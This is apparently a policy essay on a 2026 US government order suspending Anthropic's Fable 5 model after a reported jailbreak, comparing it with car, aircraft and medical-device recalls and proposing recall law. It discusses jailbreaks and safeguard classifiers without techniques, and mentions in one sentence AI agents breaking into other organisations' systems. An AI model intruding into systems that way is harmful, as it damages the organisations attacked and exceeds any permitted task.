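The promise to share information addresses the June dispute most directly, because officials would at least learn of a significant jailbreak from Anthropic instead of from a competitor or an investor. Anthropic also said it would monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

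None of these promises has an enforcement mechanism, and Anthropic did not specify the amount of computing power. It says the promises combine existing work with new proposals. It does not say whether Commerce demanded any of them in return for lifting the controls.

### What did Fable 5 have to pass?

Commerce never published the test that the models had to meet. Just Security had asked the department to explain the threat, what would remove it and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. By contrast, Italy's privacy regulator had published its conditions for ChatGPT's return, and when a regulator grounds an airline's aircraft, the airline usually knows which repair will return them to service.

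Fable 5 may have had to block the technique in the Amazon report before Lutnick would release it, and the new classifier would explain why it passed. But Lutnick also released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, so he must have had another reason for doing so. He may have relied on Anthropic's vetting of its partners or on better protection against theft.

Commerce might instead have asked whether skilled attackers could still get past Fable 5's safeguards. That would be a more useful test, but GPT-5.5 had stayed on sale after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for it. If the question was whether a jailbroken Fable 5 gave more help than other models, Anthropic's results suggest that Fable 5 would have passed on 12 June without repair. Or officials may have cared most about Anthropic's promises to cooperate, in which case they were judging the company's conduct more than its models.

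Officials could have said which kind of test they used and whether it would apply to other companies without publishing a precise pass mark. There are reasons to withhold the mark itself, since developers might train their models to meet it and neglect other weaknesses, and officials handling their first case may not have known the right number.

Rivals have an interest in whether they must match Fable 5's safeguards. Doing so may require them to accept more false alarms and delay a release while they train better classifiers. If they don't have to, Anthropic bears a burden that its competitors avoid, and an attacker can use one of their models instead. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. That would help its business, since it has already paid for the safeguards, but equal treatment is also necessary to keep dangerous help away from attackers.

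The GPT-5.6 launch did not make clear what other developers would have to do, because neither OpenAI nor the government published the standard the model had met. A developer preparing a similar model in July knew that Anthropic had added a classifier and made four promises, but not which of these steps it would have to take too.

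## What unpredictable intervention costs developers and users

A developer preparing a launch after June 2026 could not tell whether the government would recall its model, on what grounds, or for how long. Each uncertainty causes a different kind of harm.

Uncertainty about whether a recall will happen is the closest to an ordinary business risk. A developer can estimate the chance, set money aside and keep an older model running. But the chance is hard to estimate when the government sets rules in private letters to individual companies, which HSF Kramer thinks makes export requirements more volatile.

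Developers need to know why a model was recalled so that they can avoid a recall themselves. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. If officials acted because those safeguards were still too weak, the next developer should hire more safeguard engineers. If they acted because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, it should spend the money on security instead. If Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon contributed to the decision, it should hire lobbyists. All three explanations were circulating in June, and it was not clear from Lutnick's letter which was right.

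Whether customers should wait or switch suppliers depends on how long a recall lasts. On 16 June the cloud analyst David Linthicum expected Anthropic and the administration to settle their dispute within 48 hours, and to see the same thing happen again six weeks later (Roytburg, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026). On 18 June the forecasting company FutureSearch put the most likely return date around 22 July, with an 80% range from late June to the end of January 2027 (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026). For a customer that needed three weeks to switch, doing so would have been wasted effort if Linthicum was right, but badly needed if the recall ran into January.

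### Why it can pay to wait

Uncertainty can delay an investment that would be profitable on average. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) explains that a firm may do better to wait if it can't undo the investment and expects to learn something important soon. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compare an opportunity to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later but no obligation to do so. A firm that invests now gives up the option to wait, so the project has to earn enough to cover that option's value as well as its ordinary costs.

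A hypothetical developer's new model will earn $10 million a day for 300 days, until a successor replaces it. To launch the model, the developer must commit $2.6 billion to servers and other things it can't resell. Under a predictable regime, every model spends 30 of its 300 days offline for a scheduled government review. Under an unpredictable regime, there is a 20% chance that the government recalls the model for 150 days; otherwise, it leaves the model alone. The model loses an average of 30 days under either regime.

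The developer can launch now or wait 20 days. By then the government will have decided what to do about a rival's very similar model, and the developer is sure its own would get the same treatment. Waiting costs the developer 20 days of sales, because its successor model will arrive on the same date either way.

| | Predictable: 30 days lost for certain | Unpredictable: 20% chance of losing 150 days |
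|---|---|---|
| Average profit from launching now | $100 million | $100 million |
| Average profit from waiting 20 days | −$100 million | $160 million |

Under the predictable regime, the developer launches now because it would learn nothing by waiting. Under the unpredictable regime, it waits to see whether the rival's model stays on sale. If the rival's model does, the developer launches late and makes $200 million. If not, the developer cancels the launch and avoids a loss of $1.1 billion. Users therefore get the model three weeks late or not at all, even though the government removes no more days of access on average than under the predictable regime.

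This follows from what Bernanke called the "bad news principle", that only the bad outcomes affect the choice between investing now and waiting. A $100 million bonus for every model that stays on sale would add $80 million to both options in the unpredictable column, so it would not affect the choice. But if the law limited recalls to 100 days, the loss in the bad case would fall to $600 million. Launching now would then earn $200 million on average, more than waiting, even though the chance of a recall would still be 20%.

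Developers have less reason to buy safeguards when they don't know the grounds for a recall. In the same example, if $50 million of extra safeguards would cut the chance of a recall from 20% to 5%, they would save the developer $225 million on average, so it should buy them. But a developer that thinks recalls depend on politics or rumour would expect no saving and would not buy them.

The example probably exaggerates how long a leading developer would wait, since a rival could take its customers in the meantime. The developer also gains nothing by waiting if the rules will be just as unclear in a year. Customers lose much less by waiting. A bank that already uses an older model can put off rebuilding its software around a new one and miss only the new model's improvements. I therefore expect most of the delay to occur among customers, where it is harder to see than a postponed launch.

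### Why a developer might keep quiet

Unpredictable recalls also affect what a developer tells the government. A developer that finds a weakness in a model already on sale must decide whether to report it. Officials who see any sign of a weakness, whether from the developer or from a rumour, must decide whether to test the model first or suspend it first.

In this invented case, each day offline costs the developer $20 million. If the developer reports the problem, it pays $40 million for repairs and extra scrutiny if officials test first, or loses ten days of sales ($200 million) if they suspend first. If it doesn't report the problem, there is a 30% chance that an outsider will. The developer then loses $100 million if officials test first. If they suspend first, it loses 15 days of sales ($300 million), because officials start with less information.

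The table shows the developer's average loss, then the public's average loss from attacks and lost service, in millions of dollars. The public's losses are assumptions.

| Current rules | Officials test first | Officials suspend first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | 40 / 20 | 200 / 60 |
| Developer keeps quiet | 30 / 100 | 90 / 80 |

Whatever officials do, the developer loses less by keeping quiet. Officials who expect silence lose less by suspending first, since a rumour may be the only warning they get and testing without the developer's help is slow. Both sides therefore end up in the bottom right corner, with losses of 90 and 80. Both would lose less in the top left, but neither can reach that outcome by changing only its own choice.

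With two rules changed, a developer that conceals a weakness would pay a $100 million fine if officials find out. If it reports the weakness promptly, officials could suspend the model for at most five days unless tests confirm the danger.

| New rules | Officials test first | Officials suspend first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports | 40 / 20 | 100 / 40 |
| Developer keeps quiet | 60 / 100 | 120 / 80 |

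The developer is now better off reporting whatever officials do, and officials who expect a report are better off testing first. This is a stable equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Under the old rules, it was also an equilibrium for developers to stay silent and officials to suspend models suddenly, so appeals for more trust would not have been enough.

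Both changes are necessary in this example. With only the five-day limit, silence would still cost the developer $10 million less than reporting. With only the fine, reporting would cost less than silence if officials tested first but more if they suspended first, and the developer would have to guess which they would do. A fine above about $370 million would make reporting worthwhile without any limit on suspensions, but it would also give the developer a strong reason not to look for weaknesses, since it can't be fined for concealing one it never found. A law with heavy fines for concealment therefore has to require testing as well. The limit on suspensions must also bind officials. If they can set it aside whenever they like, the developer faces the same situation as in the first table.

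#### How the news travelled in June

In June the government heard about the weakness from Amazon, not from Anthropic. Amazon had first shared its findings with Anthropic, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. Axios reported that Amazon then took them to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Bessent was a sensible person to call about a threat to banks, but a company without Amazon's contacts might not have reached him.

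Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic but also sells rival models. Linthicum told Fortune that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". There is no evidence that Amazon exaggerated its findings to hurt a competitor, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general. Still, if officials act on reports before testing them, a company can get a competitor's product off the market with little effort by reporting a flaw. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response to a flaw is to tell the company and let it fix the problem. Anthropic received the report in June but had little time to use it.

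Anthropic has remained open about jailbreaks since the order, at least in public. It promised to tell officials about significant ones and opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws. This counts against the first table, although Anthropic made these promises while negotiating an end to the order, and a developer that had chosen silence would not have announced that choice. In October the company warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Other developers have a reason to say less about danger if speaking openly brings punishment.

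### Did developers release less?

Several people predicted in June that the order would affect other developers. The entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky wrote that it "changes the rules for the entire industry", according to an AFP report in Japan Today. Linthicum spoke of a "chilling effect" on research and thought OpenAI might hesitate over its next model. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases by frontier developers.

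Companies kept releasing models, although OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. By 26 October, when Anthropic published its prospectus (the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares), Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released its next flagship, Astra. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* compares all three models. These releases don't refute Anthropic's warning of a halt, because the government never applied the June standard to everyone.

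A slower release schedule would also not prove that developers feared a recall, because other events could have delayed a launch. Over the summer, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The releases that went ahead rule out a general freeze, but a developer could still have held back a particular model for a few weeks without anyone else knowing.

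### Investors and revenue

Anthropic's planned share sale added to the pressure on the company during the dispute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*, but investors reacted mildly. Contracts for betting on Anthropic's future share price on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, fell about 4% within minutes of the news but rose above their earlier price within days, according to Oninvest. Few people trade such contracts, so their price is weak evidence about investors in general.

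FutureSearch compared its forecasts from before and after the order. Its central forecasts hardly moved, but the bad outcomes got worse:

| Forecast | Before the order | 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the share sale | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Late end of the 80% range | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Chance of a sale before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Median value 90 days after the sale | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
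| Low end of the 80% range for that value | $750 billion | $627 billion |

FutureSearch attributes the small rise in the median value to SpaceX's successful share sale, not to the order. After Commerce lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised the low end to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgments, but they fit the bad news principle: the order mattered because it made a very bad outcome easier to imagine, and most of that effect was not visible in the average.

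Anthropic sold its shares earlier than FutureSearch's median date. On 18 November it priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors who had read about the June order in the prospectus still bought shares, though we can't know whether they would have paid more without it.

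The company's revenue also kept growing, from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.5 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third, which began in July. The first two figures are estimates based on the first-half total of $16.3 billion and the 47% growth from the second quarter to the third.

Revenue growth slowed sharply, from about 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The dates don't fit the recall order well as the cause. Fable 5 was offline from 12 to 30 June, so sales lost during the shutdown belong to the second quarter, and the model was back on the first day of the third. Some customers may have stayed away afterwards because they no longer trusted the supply, but thezvi gives other explanations for the slower quarter: rivals' models had improved, customers disliked Fable 5's data-retention rule, and demand may be seasonal. That rule is one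 of the model's safeguards, so some of the lost growth could be due to a safety measure rather than the recall.

The June case is a poor measure of how much a recall can harm a developer. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers had built much on it. Anthropic's popular coding product, Claude Code, ran on older models that the order did not cover. Recalling a model that had been in use for a year would do far more damage.

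Anthropic describes the June restrictions in its prospectus and warns that similar actions could follow, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Companies disclose risks broadly, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic considers another order.

### Customers and backup suppliers

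Gartner, a research firm that advises corporate technology departments, called dependence on a single model "a fatal liability" in its *First Take* and urged customers to pay for backups. It added that most business contracts do not provide for a suspension by the government. Forrester, a competing firm, advised in *Total Recall* asking software suppliers whether they had tested their own fallbacks.

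There is little public evidence of how many customers followed this advice. The clearest case of a large customer moving away is the Pentagon, which said in June that it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, but it had begun doing so months earlier because of the dispute over military use. The prospectus warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, but *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also connects that warning to the Pentagon dispute. Meanwhile, the number of customers bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year grew from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 at the end of September.

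A customer can buy more from Anthropic and still pay for a backup. If each of those 11,900 customers spent $50,000 on testing a second model, the total would be about $600 million, whether or not another recall came. Some of that money would be well spent anyway, because a backup also helps during outages.

Greenberg Traurig warned that American customers with foreign staff might also need to control which employees and automated systems can access a restricted model. A company that expects another order based on nationality may prefer a weaker model that all its staff can use.

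### Foreign buyers

Foreign governments reacted more strongly than investors, since the order was aimed at their citizens. Two days later, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). In Europe, politicians as far apart as the French centrist Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders of the Dutch far right called for more independence in AI (Shamir, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). Fortune (2026) called European companies "collateral damage" in a dispute between the administration and an American developer.

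The order also worked against the administration's own programme to sell the country's "full AI technology stack" abroad. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy". The problem remained after the controls ended, because Commerce could withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out in July.

How much business this will cost American developers is unclear. The European Union had launched its plan to depend less on foreign technology before the order, and German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the order as strengthening that existing policy. European researchers quoted by The Decoder agreed that the order was a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do. Europe has few good alternatives, and data centres take years to build. Buyers who want to leave may have to keep buying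 American models for now, so strong sales in 2026 wouldn't show that they have forgiven the order. A better test would compare Anthropic's sales in Canada and Europe with its American sales over the next few years, particularly new multi-year contracts.

### The case for keeping developers guessing

Some uncertainty may be useful. If officials recall every model that scores above 70 on a test of dangerous abilities, a developer that knows this can train a model to score 69. If it knows only that the limit is between 60 and 80, it may stop at 60. A developer also has less reason to look for weaknesses before launch if it is sure it will get time to repair them. Linthicum argued that anyone investing in technology powerful enough to frighten people should have expected the government to step in.

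But uncertainty deters recklessness only if reckless developers are more likely to suffer. If recalls fall on careful and careless developers alike, they discourage releases in general, and a bold company may still gamble on a score of 79. The June order was confusing on this point. It applied to a model whose developer had just doubled its safeguards team, while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale despite its universal jailbreak. If officials wanted a higher bar for Mythos-class models, announcing it in advance would have deterred weak safeguards on those models at least as well.

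Governments can also keep the tests unpredictable while making the consequences predictable. Taxpayers know the tax rates and penalties, but not whether they will be audited this year. An AI regulator could hide its test questions and inspect without notice, but publish the grounds for a recall and how long one can last. Helen Toner suggested to Axios that someone should assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, because there is commercial pressure to rush checks done just before a release. Regular checks would also make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for a single test date.

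The objection about repair time is harder to answer, because any protection for developers that report a weakness makes a careless launch less risky for them. A law could reduce the problem by protecting only developers that tested properly before release. Officials could then suspend a model without the five-day limit if its developer reported a jailbreak that a week of ordinary testing would have found.

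## How recalls work for cars, aircraft and medical devices

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices also face the risk that the government will take a product out of use, but they can read the procedure in advance. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles cars, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) medical devices. Their procedures differ most in whether the company gets a hearing before or after it has to comply.

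| | Cars | Aircraft | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | NHTSA | FAA | FDA |
| Evidence needed | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | An unsafe condition likely to affect other aircraft of the same design, or an emergency | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death |
| When the company is heard | Before the final order, normally about 30 days after an initial decision | Before an ordinary directive, but after an emergency order | Within 10 days after the first order and before any recall order |
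| How it ends | The manufacturer repairs, replaces or refunds | The operator completes the required work, or the FAA lifts the order | The FDA cancels the order, or ends it once the company has removed or corrected the device |
| Use of compulsion | One order in April 2026, the first in decades, against about 1,000 recalls a year | Several hundred binding directives a year, but few groundings of a whole fleet | Rare, against more than 700 recalls a year in 2005–2009 |

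### Cars: the hearing comes before the order

The steps for recalling cars come from the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* and NHTSA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards Enforcement and Defects Investigation*.

1. NHTSA investigates complaints, crash reports and test results.
2. If it finds a safety defect, it makes an initial decision. It must tell the manufacturer immediately, share the information it relied on and publish a notice.
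3. The manufacturer and anyone else with an interest can argue that there is no defect or that it does not affect safety. They can do so in writing or at a public meeting, without cross-examining witnesses.
4. NHTSA makes a final decision and gives its reasons. If it still finds a defect, it orders the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect.
5. The manufacturer chooses whether to repair the car, replace it or refund its price less depreciation. The owner normally pays nothing.

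Under the U.S. Code, a repair that is still inadequate 60 days after the owner brings the car in counts as evidence that the manufacturer has taken too long. The manufacturer must then replace the car or refund the money. A manufacturer can challenge a recall order in court, but NHTSA can meanwhile make it send owners a provisional notice. Under the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*, the notice explains the defect and tells owners that the company disputes it.

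Section 30118 requires NHTSA to hear the manufacturer before ordering a recall, though the agency can advise owners not to drive in the meantime. Because Congress put this requirement in a statute, a new administration cannot remove it by changing its own rules. The Transportation Department's wider enforcement rules have been less stable. The department repealed a set of procedural reforms in 2021 and reinstated them in May 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026).

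Few cases reach a final order, because manufacturers must themselves recall a car once they decide it has a safety defect. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 997 recalls in 2025. Manufacturers began 874 without the agency's involvement and 123 after an investigation. Those 123 covered about half of the 31 million vehicles and parts recalled that year, so counting cases alone understates the importance of the agency's pressure.

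An initial decision is often enough to make a company agree to a recall. NHTSA made one against Firestone tyres on 4 October 2001, and the company announced a recall less than two weeks later, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *What Do the Takata Recalls Really Mean?*. When companies fought in court, NHTSA won eight times before automakers won twice, in 1987 and 1998, according to Carscoops.

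Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* describes the order of 29 April 2026 as an exception to the rule. The order concerned replacement air bag inflators marked DTN60DB, which had burst in twelve crashes and killed ten drivers. NHTSA received the first complaint in June 2023 but did not open a formal investigation until October 2025. It issued the final order just over six months later, 27 days after its initial decision.

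DTN, the Chinese company whose name the marking suggests, objected that the inflators might be counterfeit and that other parts might have caused the deaths. NHTSA replied in its *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* that autopsy and police reports linked the injuries to the inflators, and that the inflators were dangerous whoever had made them.

The order bans further sales, but NHTSA does not know which cars contain the inflators, because the inflators were probably imported illegally. The agency says in *What to Know* that a traditional recall is unlikely. A regulator would have the same problem with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

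A hearing can also lead the agency to reconsider. In July 2024 NHTSA repeated its view that manufacturers should recall about 49 million vehicles with inflators from ARC Automotive, after seven had ruptured in the United States. Automakers replied that the inflators differed between vehicles and factories. The agency then held off on the recall and kept investigating (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. hits pause on massive recall*). The investigation had begun in 2015 and was still pending when Sidley wrote about the April 2026 order. The hearing may have prevented millions of needless repairs, but if NHTSA was right about the defect, drivers have had dangerous inflators for more than a decade.

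### A recall by software update

Tesla's recall of its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, is closer to what a government might want from an AI developer. Autopilot steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after Teslas using it had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. The agency concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed but filed a recall in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began, so NHTSA never had to make an initial decision.

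Tesla carried out the recall of 2,031,220 vehicles through a software update, so owners did not have to take them anywhere. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Drivers who repeatedly failed those checks could temporarily lose automated steering, but everyone else kept Autopilot. This was legally a recall, although owners kept their cars. Such updates have become common. By NHTSA's count, they fully or partly fixed about 6.8 million of the vehicles recalled in 2024.

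In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, this time into whether the update worked, because some updated cars had crashed. Tesla had also told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla could send the update to two million cars quickly, but only crashes and further tests showed that it might be inadequate.

### Aircraft: the FAA can act first

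Unlike NHTSA, the FAA can issue an order immediately and without notice if an air safety emergency requires it (49 U.S.C. § 46105(c)). It must then begin a proceeding on the emergency at once. A company normally has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

For most problems the FAA uses an airworthiness directive, a binding rule for every aircraft, engine or part of a particular design. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and invites comments before the rule takes effect, but in urgent cases it can invite them afterwards. Nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply, but an operator can propose another way to reach the same level of safety.

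Voluntary recalls matter less for aircraft than for cars. Manufacturers send airlines service bulletins that recommend repairs, and the FAA makes many of the important ones compulsory. The FAA rarely grounds a whole fleet, though it grounded the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013.

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known grounding followed two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply, which caused an automated system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

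After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the planes keep flying. Its internal analysis in December 2018 estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if nobody fixed it. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes might have a common cause.

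Its emergency order gave that reason but no end date. It also let the FAA permit flights without passengers, so airlines could move planes for storage or repair. In August 2020 the agency published its proposed conditions for the plane's return and took comments for 45 days. It issued the final directive and lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Before carrying passengers again, an operator had to:

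- install software that made MCAS compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots able to overpower it
- install a working alert for disagreement between the sensors
- revise the flight manual and reroute some wiring
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers.

Pilots also had to complete new training, including time in a simulator. Anyone could read the list and the FAA's answers to objections.

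A regulator can produce a clear list of required inspections and repairs in less than 20 months. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 planes the next day. It approved a detailed inspection procedure 18 days after the grounding, so airlines knew what to inspect and repair. The June order against Fable 5 also lasted 18 days, but other AI developers never learned which tests the model had to pass.

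### Medical devices: stop, hear, then recall

The FDA also acts before the hearing, but the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* sets a date for it. If the agency finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it must order the company to immediately stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it.

The company can then have an informal hearing within 10 days about whether the order is justified and whether the FDA should add a recall. If the grounds are inadequate, the FDA must cancel the order. If it decides on a recall, it sets a timetable and requires progress reports. The FDA's rules also let the company ask for a written review, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Recall Authority* has a separate section on how orders end. The statute sets no deadline for the decision after the hearing.

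Congress also recognised that taking a device away can hurt people. The FDA may not order a recall from individual patients, since removing an implant, for example, can require surgery. It also may not order one from hospitals if removing the device would be more dangerous than leaving it in use.

The FDA rarely needs its power to order a device recall. The Government Accountability Office counted 3,510 device recalls from 2005 to 2009, nearly all of them voluntary. Philips began a voluntary recall in June 2021 because foam in its breathing machines could break down and enter the user's airway. The FDA later ordered the company to notify patients properly, using a milder power under the same section of the law. The agency also advised patients to talk to a doctor before they stopped using the machines.

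Congress has varied this procedure for other products. For food, the U.S. Code requires a hearing within two days. For cosmetics, officials must first give the company a chance to stop sales and recall the product voluntarily. If they then issue an order, the Code provides for a hearing within 10 days. The government describes a similar sequence on 12 June, when it says officials ordered Anthropic to act only after the company had refused a request. But Anthropic would have had a hearing by 14 June under the food rule, and by 22 June under the cosmetics or device rules.

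### Weaknesses that nobody can fully fix

People constantly find new ways around a model's safeguards, and developers cannot fix them all. Car regulators also receive far more reports than they can pursue. According to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*, owners sent about 76,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, and the agency opened 38 investigations. Regulators can therefore manage a constant flow of reports if they have a way to pick out the serious ones.

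The threshold for a car recall would not work for AI models. A manufacturer has to remedy any safety-related defect unless NHTSA agrees that it is inconsequential. Since every frontier model has jailbreaks, a similar rule would keep all of them under permanent recall. The medical device standard would work better because it depends on how likely serious harm is.

The idea of a finished repair also doesn't apply to AI models. Replacing a defective airbag inflator removes the danger it posed, but a classifier that blocks one jailbreak leaves others. The FAA could give airlines a short list of required fixes because engineers had identified what was wrong with MCAS. Officials could still publish conditions for a model's return, but since no developer could eliminate every jailbreak, those conditions would have to name a particular weakness or set a level of resistance to attack.

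### Users who want to cause harm

Car law already covers some misuse, as the Tesla case shows. An inattentive driver usually benefits from a repair, although some Tesla drivers hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the attention check. With AI models, a regulator would have to expect attackers, the people who worry it most, to try to defeat a repair in a similar way.

Past harm is a weaker guide to risk for AI models than for cars. A jailbreak becomes more dangerous as more attackers learn of it, whereas an airbag inflator is no more likely to burst after its owner reads about the defect. NHTSA had twelve ruptures to examine, but an AI regulator may have no known victims before a serious attack, so a rule that required accidents first would often lead it to act too late. Waiting for accidents can be deadly even when nobody intends harm, as the 737 MAX showed.

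NHTSA's duty to publish the information behind an initial decision would also need changing for AI models, since publishing a working jailbreak would spread it. The agency's rules already protect some confidential material. A regulator could publish only a summary and give all the evidence to the developer, which needs to see it to contest it.

Under the device statute, the FDA can order a repair, replacement or refund only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that careless use by someone else did not cause the risk. A similar condition for AI models would let a developer blame an attacker in almost every case. The FDA's separate power to stop distribution has no such condition, which makes it the better precedent.

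### One switch for every user

Car recalls are slow and incomplete. NHTSA's average completion rates for vehicle recalls from 2014 to 2024 range from 61.5% to 73.4% by year, even though the repairs are free. Shutting down a hosted model affects all its users within hours, so a regulator would not need years of reports on how many people had responded.

Exceptions matter more for AI models than for cars, because a driver can usually keep using a recalled car while waiting for parts, but a hospital loses a suspended model at once. Rules for recalling models should therefore adopt the FDA's rule against removing a device when removal is more dangerous than leaving it in use. They should also adopt a provision for rental cars, which lets a company keep renting out a recalled car before the final repair is ready if it makes a temporary change that eliminates the risk. For a model, that change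 could be a crude filter on code.

The device recall procedure would have one fewer stage if it were applied to a hosted AI model. With a physical device, the company first stops sales, and a hearing can then be used to decide whether it must also collect the units already sold. A suspended hosted model leaves nothing to collect, so the only question at the hearing would be whether to continue, narrow or end the suspension. Because users lose all access on the first day, the two-day hearing limit for food suits a model better than the ten-day limit for devices, though a technical dispute might need a second hearing later.

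The same switch also makes a mistaken suspension easier to reverse. Boeing and the airlines had to modify and test every 737 MAX, while Anthropic restored Fable 5 a day after the controls ended. This supports an emergency power like the FAA's for severe dangers, since a mistaken suspension does limited damage if officials lift it within days.

### Tests that are still immature

The FAA could judge Boeing's repair against detailed certification standards, using simulators and test flights. But those methods had failed to catch the flaw before the crashes, partly because the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. AI developers also do much of the testing of their models themselves. Testers of AI models have no comparable standards, so a rule that a suspended model can return once it passes "the standard test" would, for now, have no agreed test to refer to.

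Requiring the same proof as for a car recall before any order would also be unrealistic when the danger is urgent. Even in the DTN case, which was hurried and involved ten deaths, the formal investigation and decisions took six months.

Weak tests are a good reason to keep the hearing, because the company may know something the regulator does not, as the automakers apparently did in the ARC case. Written reasons would let a developer point to the test that officials had misread. Weak tests also make follow-up more valuable after a model returns, since a new classifier may fail in ways nobody tested, much as NHTSA feared with Tesla's update.

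None of the three procedures limits how long a product can stay off the market. The 737 MAX order had no end date, and the device statute sets a deadline only for the hearing. An open-ended order is easier to defend when engineers can find a fault and show that they have fixed it. Officials could keep finding new jailbreaks in an AI model indefinitely, so its developer would need a time limit that product law does not provide.

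## Writing a predictable law: the elements and the bills

A law written for AI models could include the time limit that product law lacks. Since June, members of Congress have introduced two detailed House bills on shutting models down and a pair of bills that would pause advanced AI development. Senators have also negotiated over a power to block unsafe releases. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

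### Ten choices for the drafter

The table lists what a law on recalls has to settle, with one workable answer for each choice.

| Element | The choice | A workable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | Harm that has happened, or a risk of harm | A reasonable probability of severe harm to which the model would contribute materially |
| Deciding body | One office that tests and decides, or two | Technical staff test the model and a named official decides |
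| Evidence | A report from outside, or the government's own tests | A report for the first few days, tests after that |
| Notice | None, or time to respond and repair | At least 24 hours, unless the official explains in writing why that is too long |
| Measure | Whatever the official prefers, or the mildest that works | The mildest that works, with exceptions for users whom a shutdown would endanger |
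| Time limit | Open-ended, or a fixed end date | A few days at first, with fresh evidence for each extension |
| Review | Inside the department, or in court | A hearing within days and a judge within weeks |
| Equal treatment | One model at a time, or all comparable models | The same test for the closest rivals, with reasons for any difference |
| Published reasons | Secret, or public with parts removed | A public summary at once and the full evidence for the developer |
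| Emergency track | One procedure for everything, or a faster one for urgent cases | Immediate orders that expire quickly |

These answers depend on each other. A rumour may justify switching a model off for a weekend, but not for six months, so a law that lets the government act on weak evidence needs a short time limit.

The same idea answers the objection that legal procedure is too slow for emergencies. A law could let an official suspend a model at once on a credible report, but only for five days. To continue for another 25 days, government testers would have to find that the model gives attackers serious help. Any suspension beyond 30 days would need a judge's approval. Under this law, Commerce could still have switched off Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, but it would have needed a test result by 17 June to keep it off. If the tests had taken longer, it could have asked the judge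 for more time.

The trigger is harder to write. A law that required harm to have already occurred would apply too late, and one that allowed action on any risk would cover every frontier model. The drafter therefore has to specify how likely and how severe the harm must be, and whether to count help that other AI models already provide.

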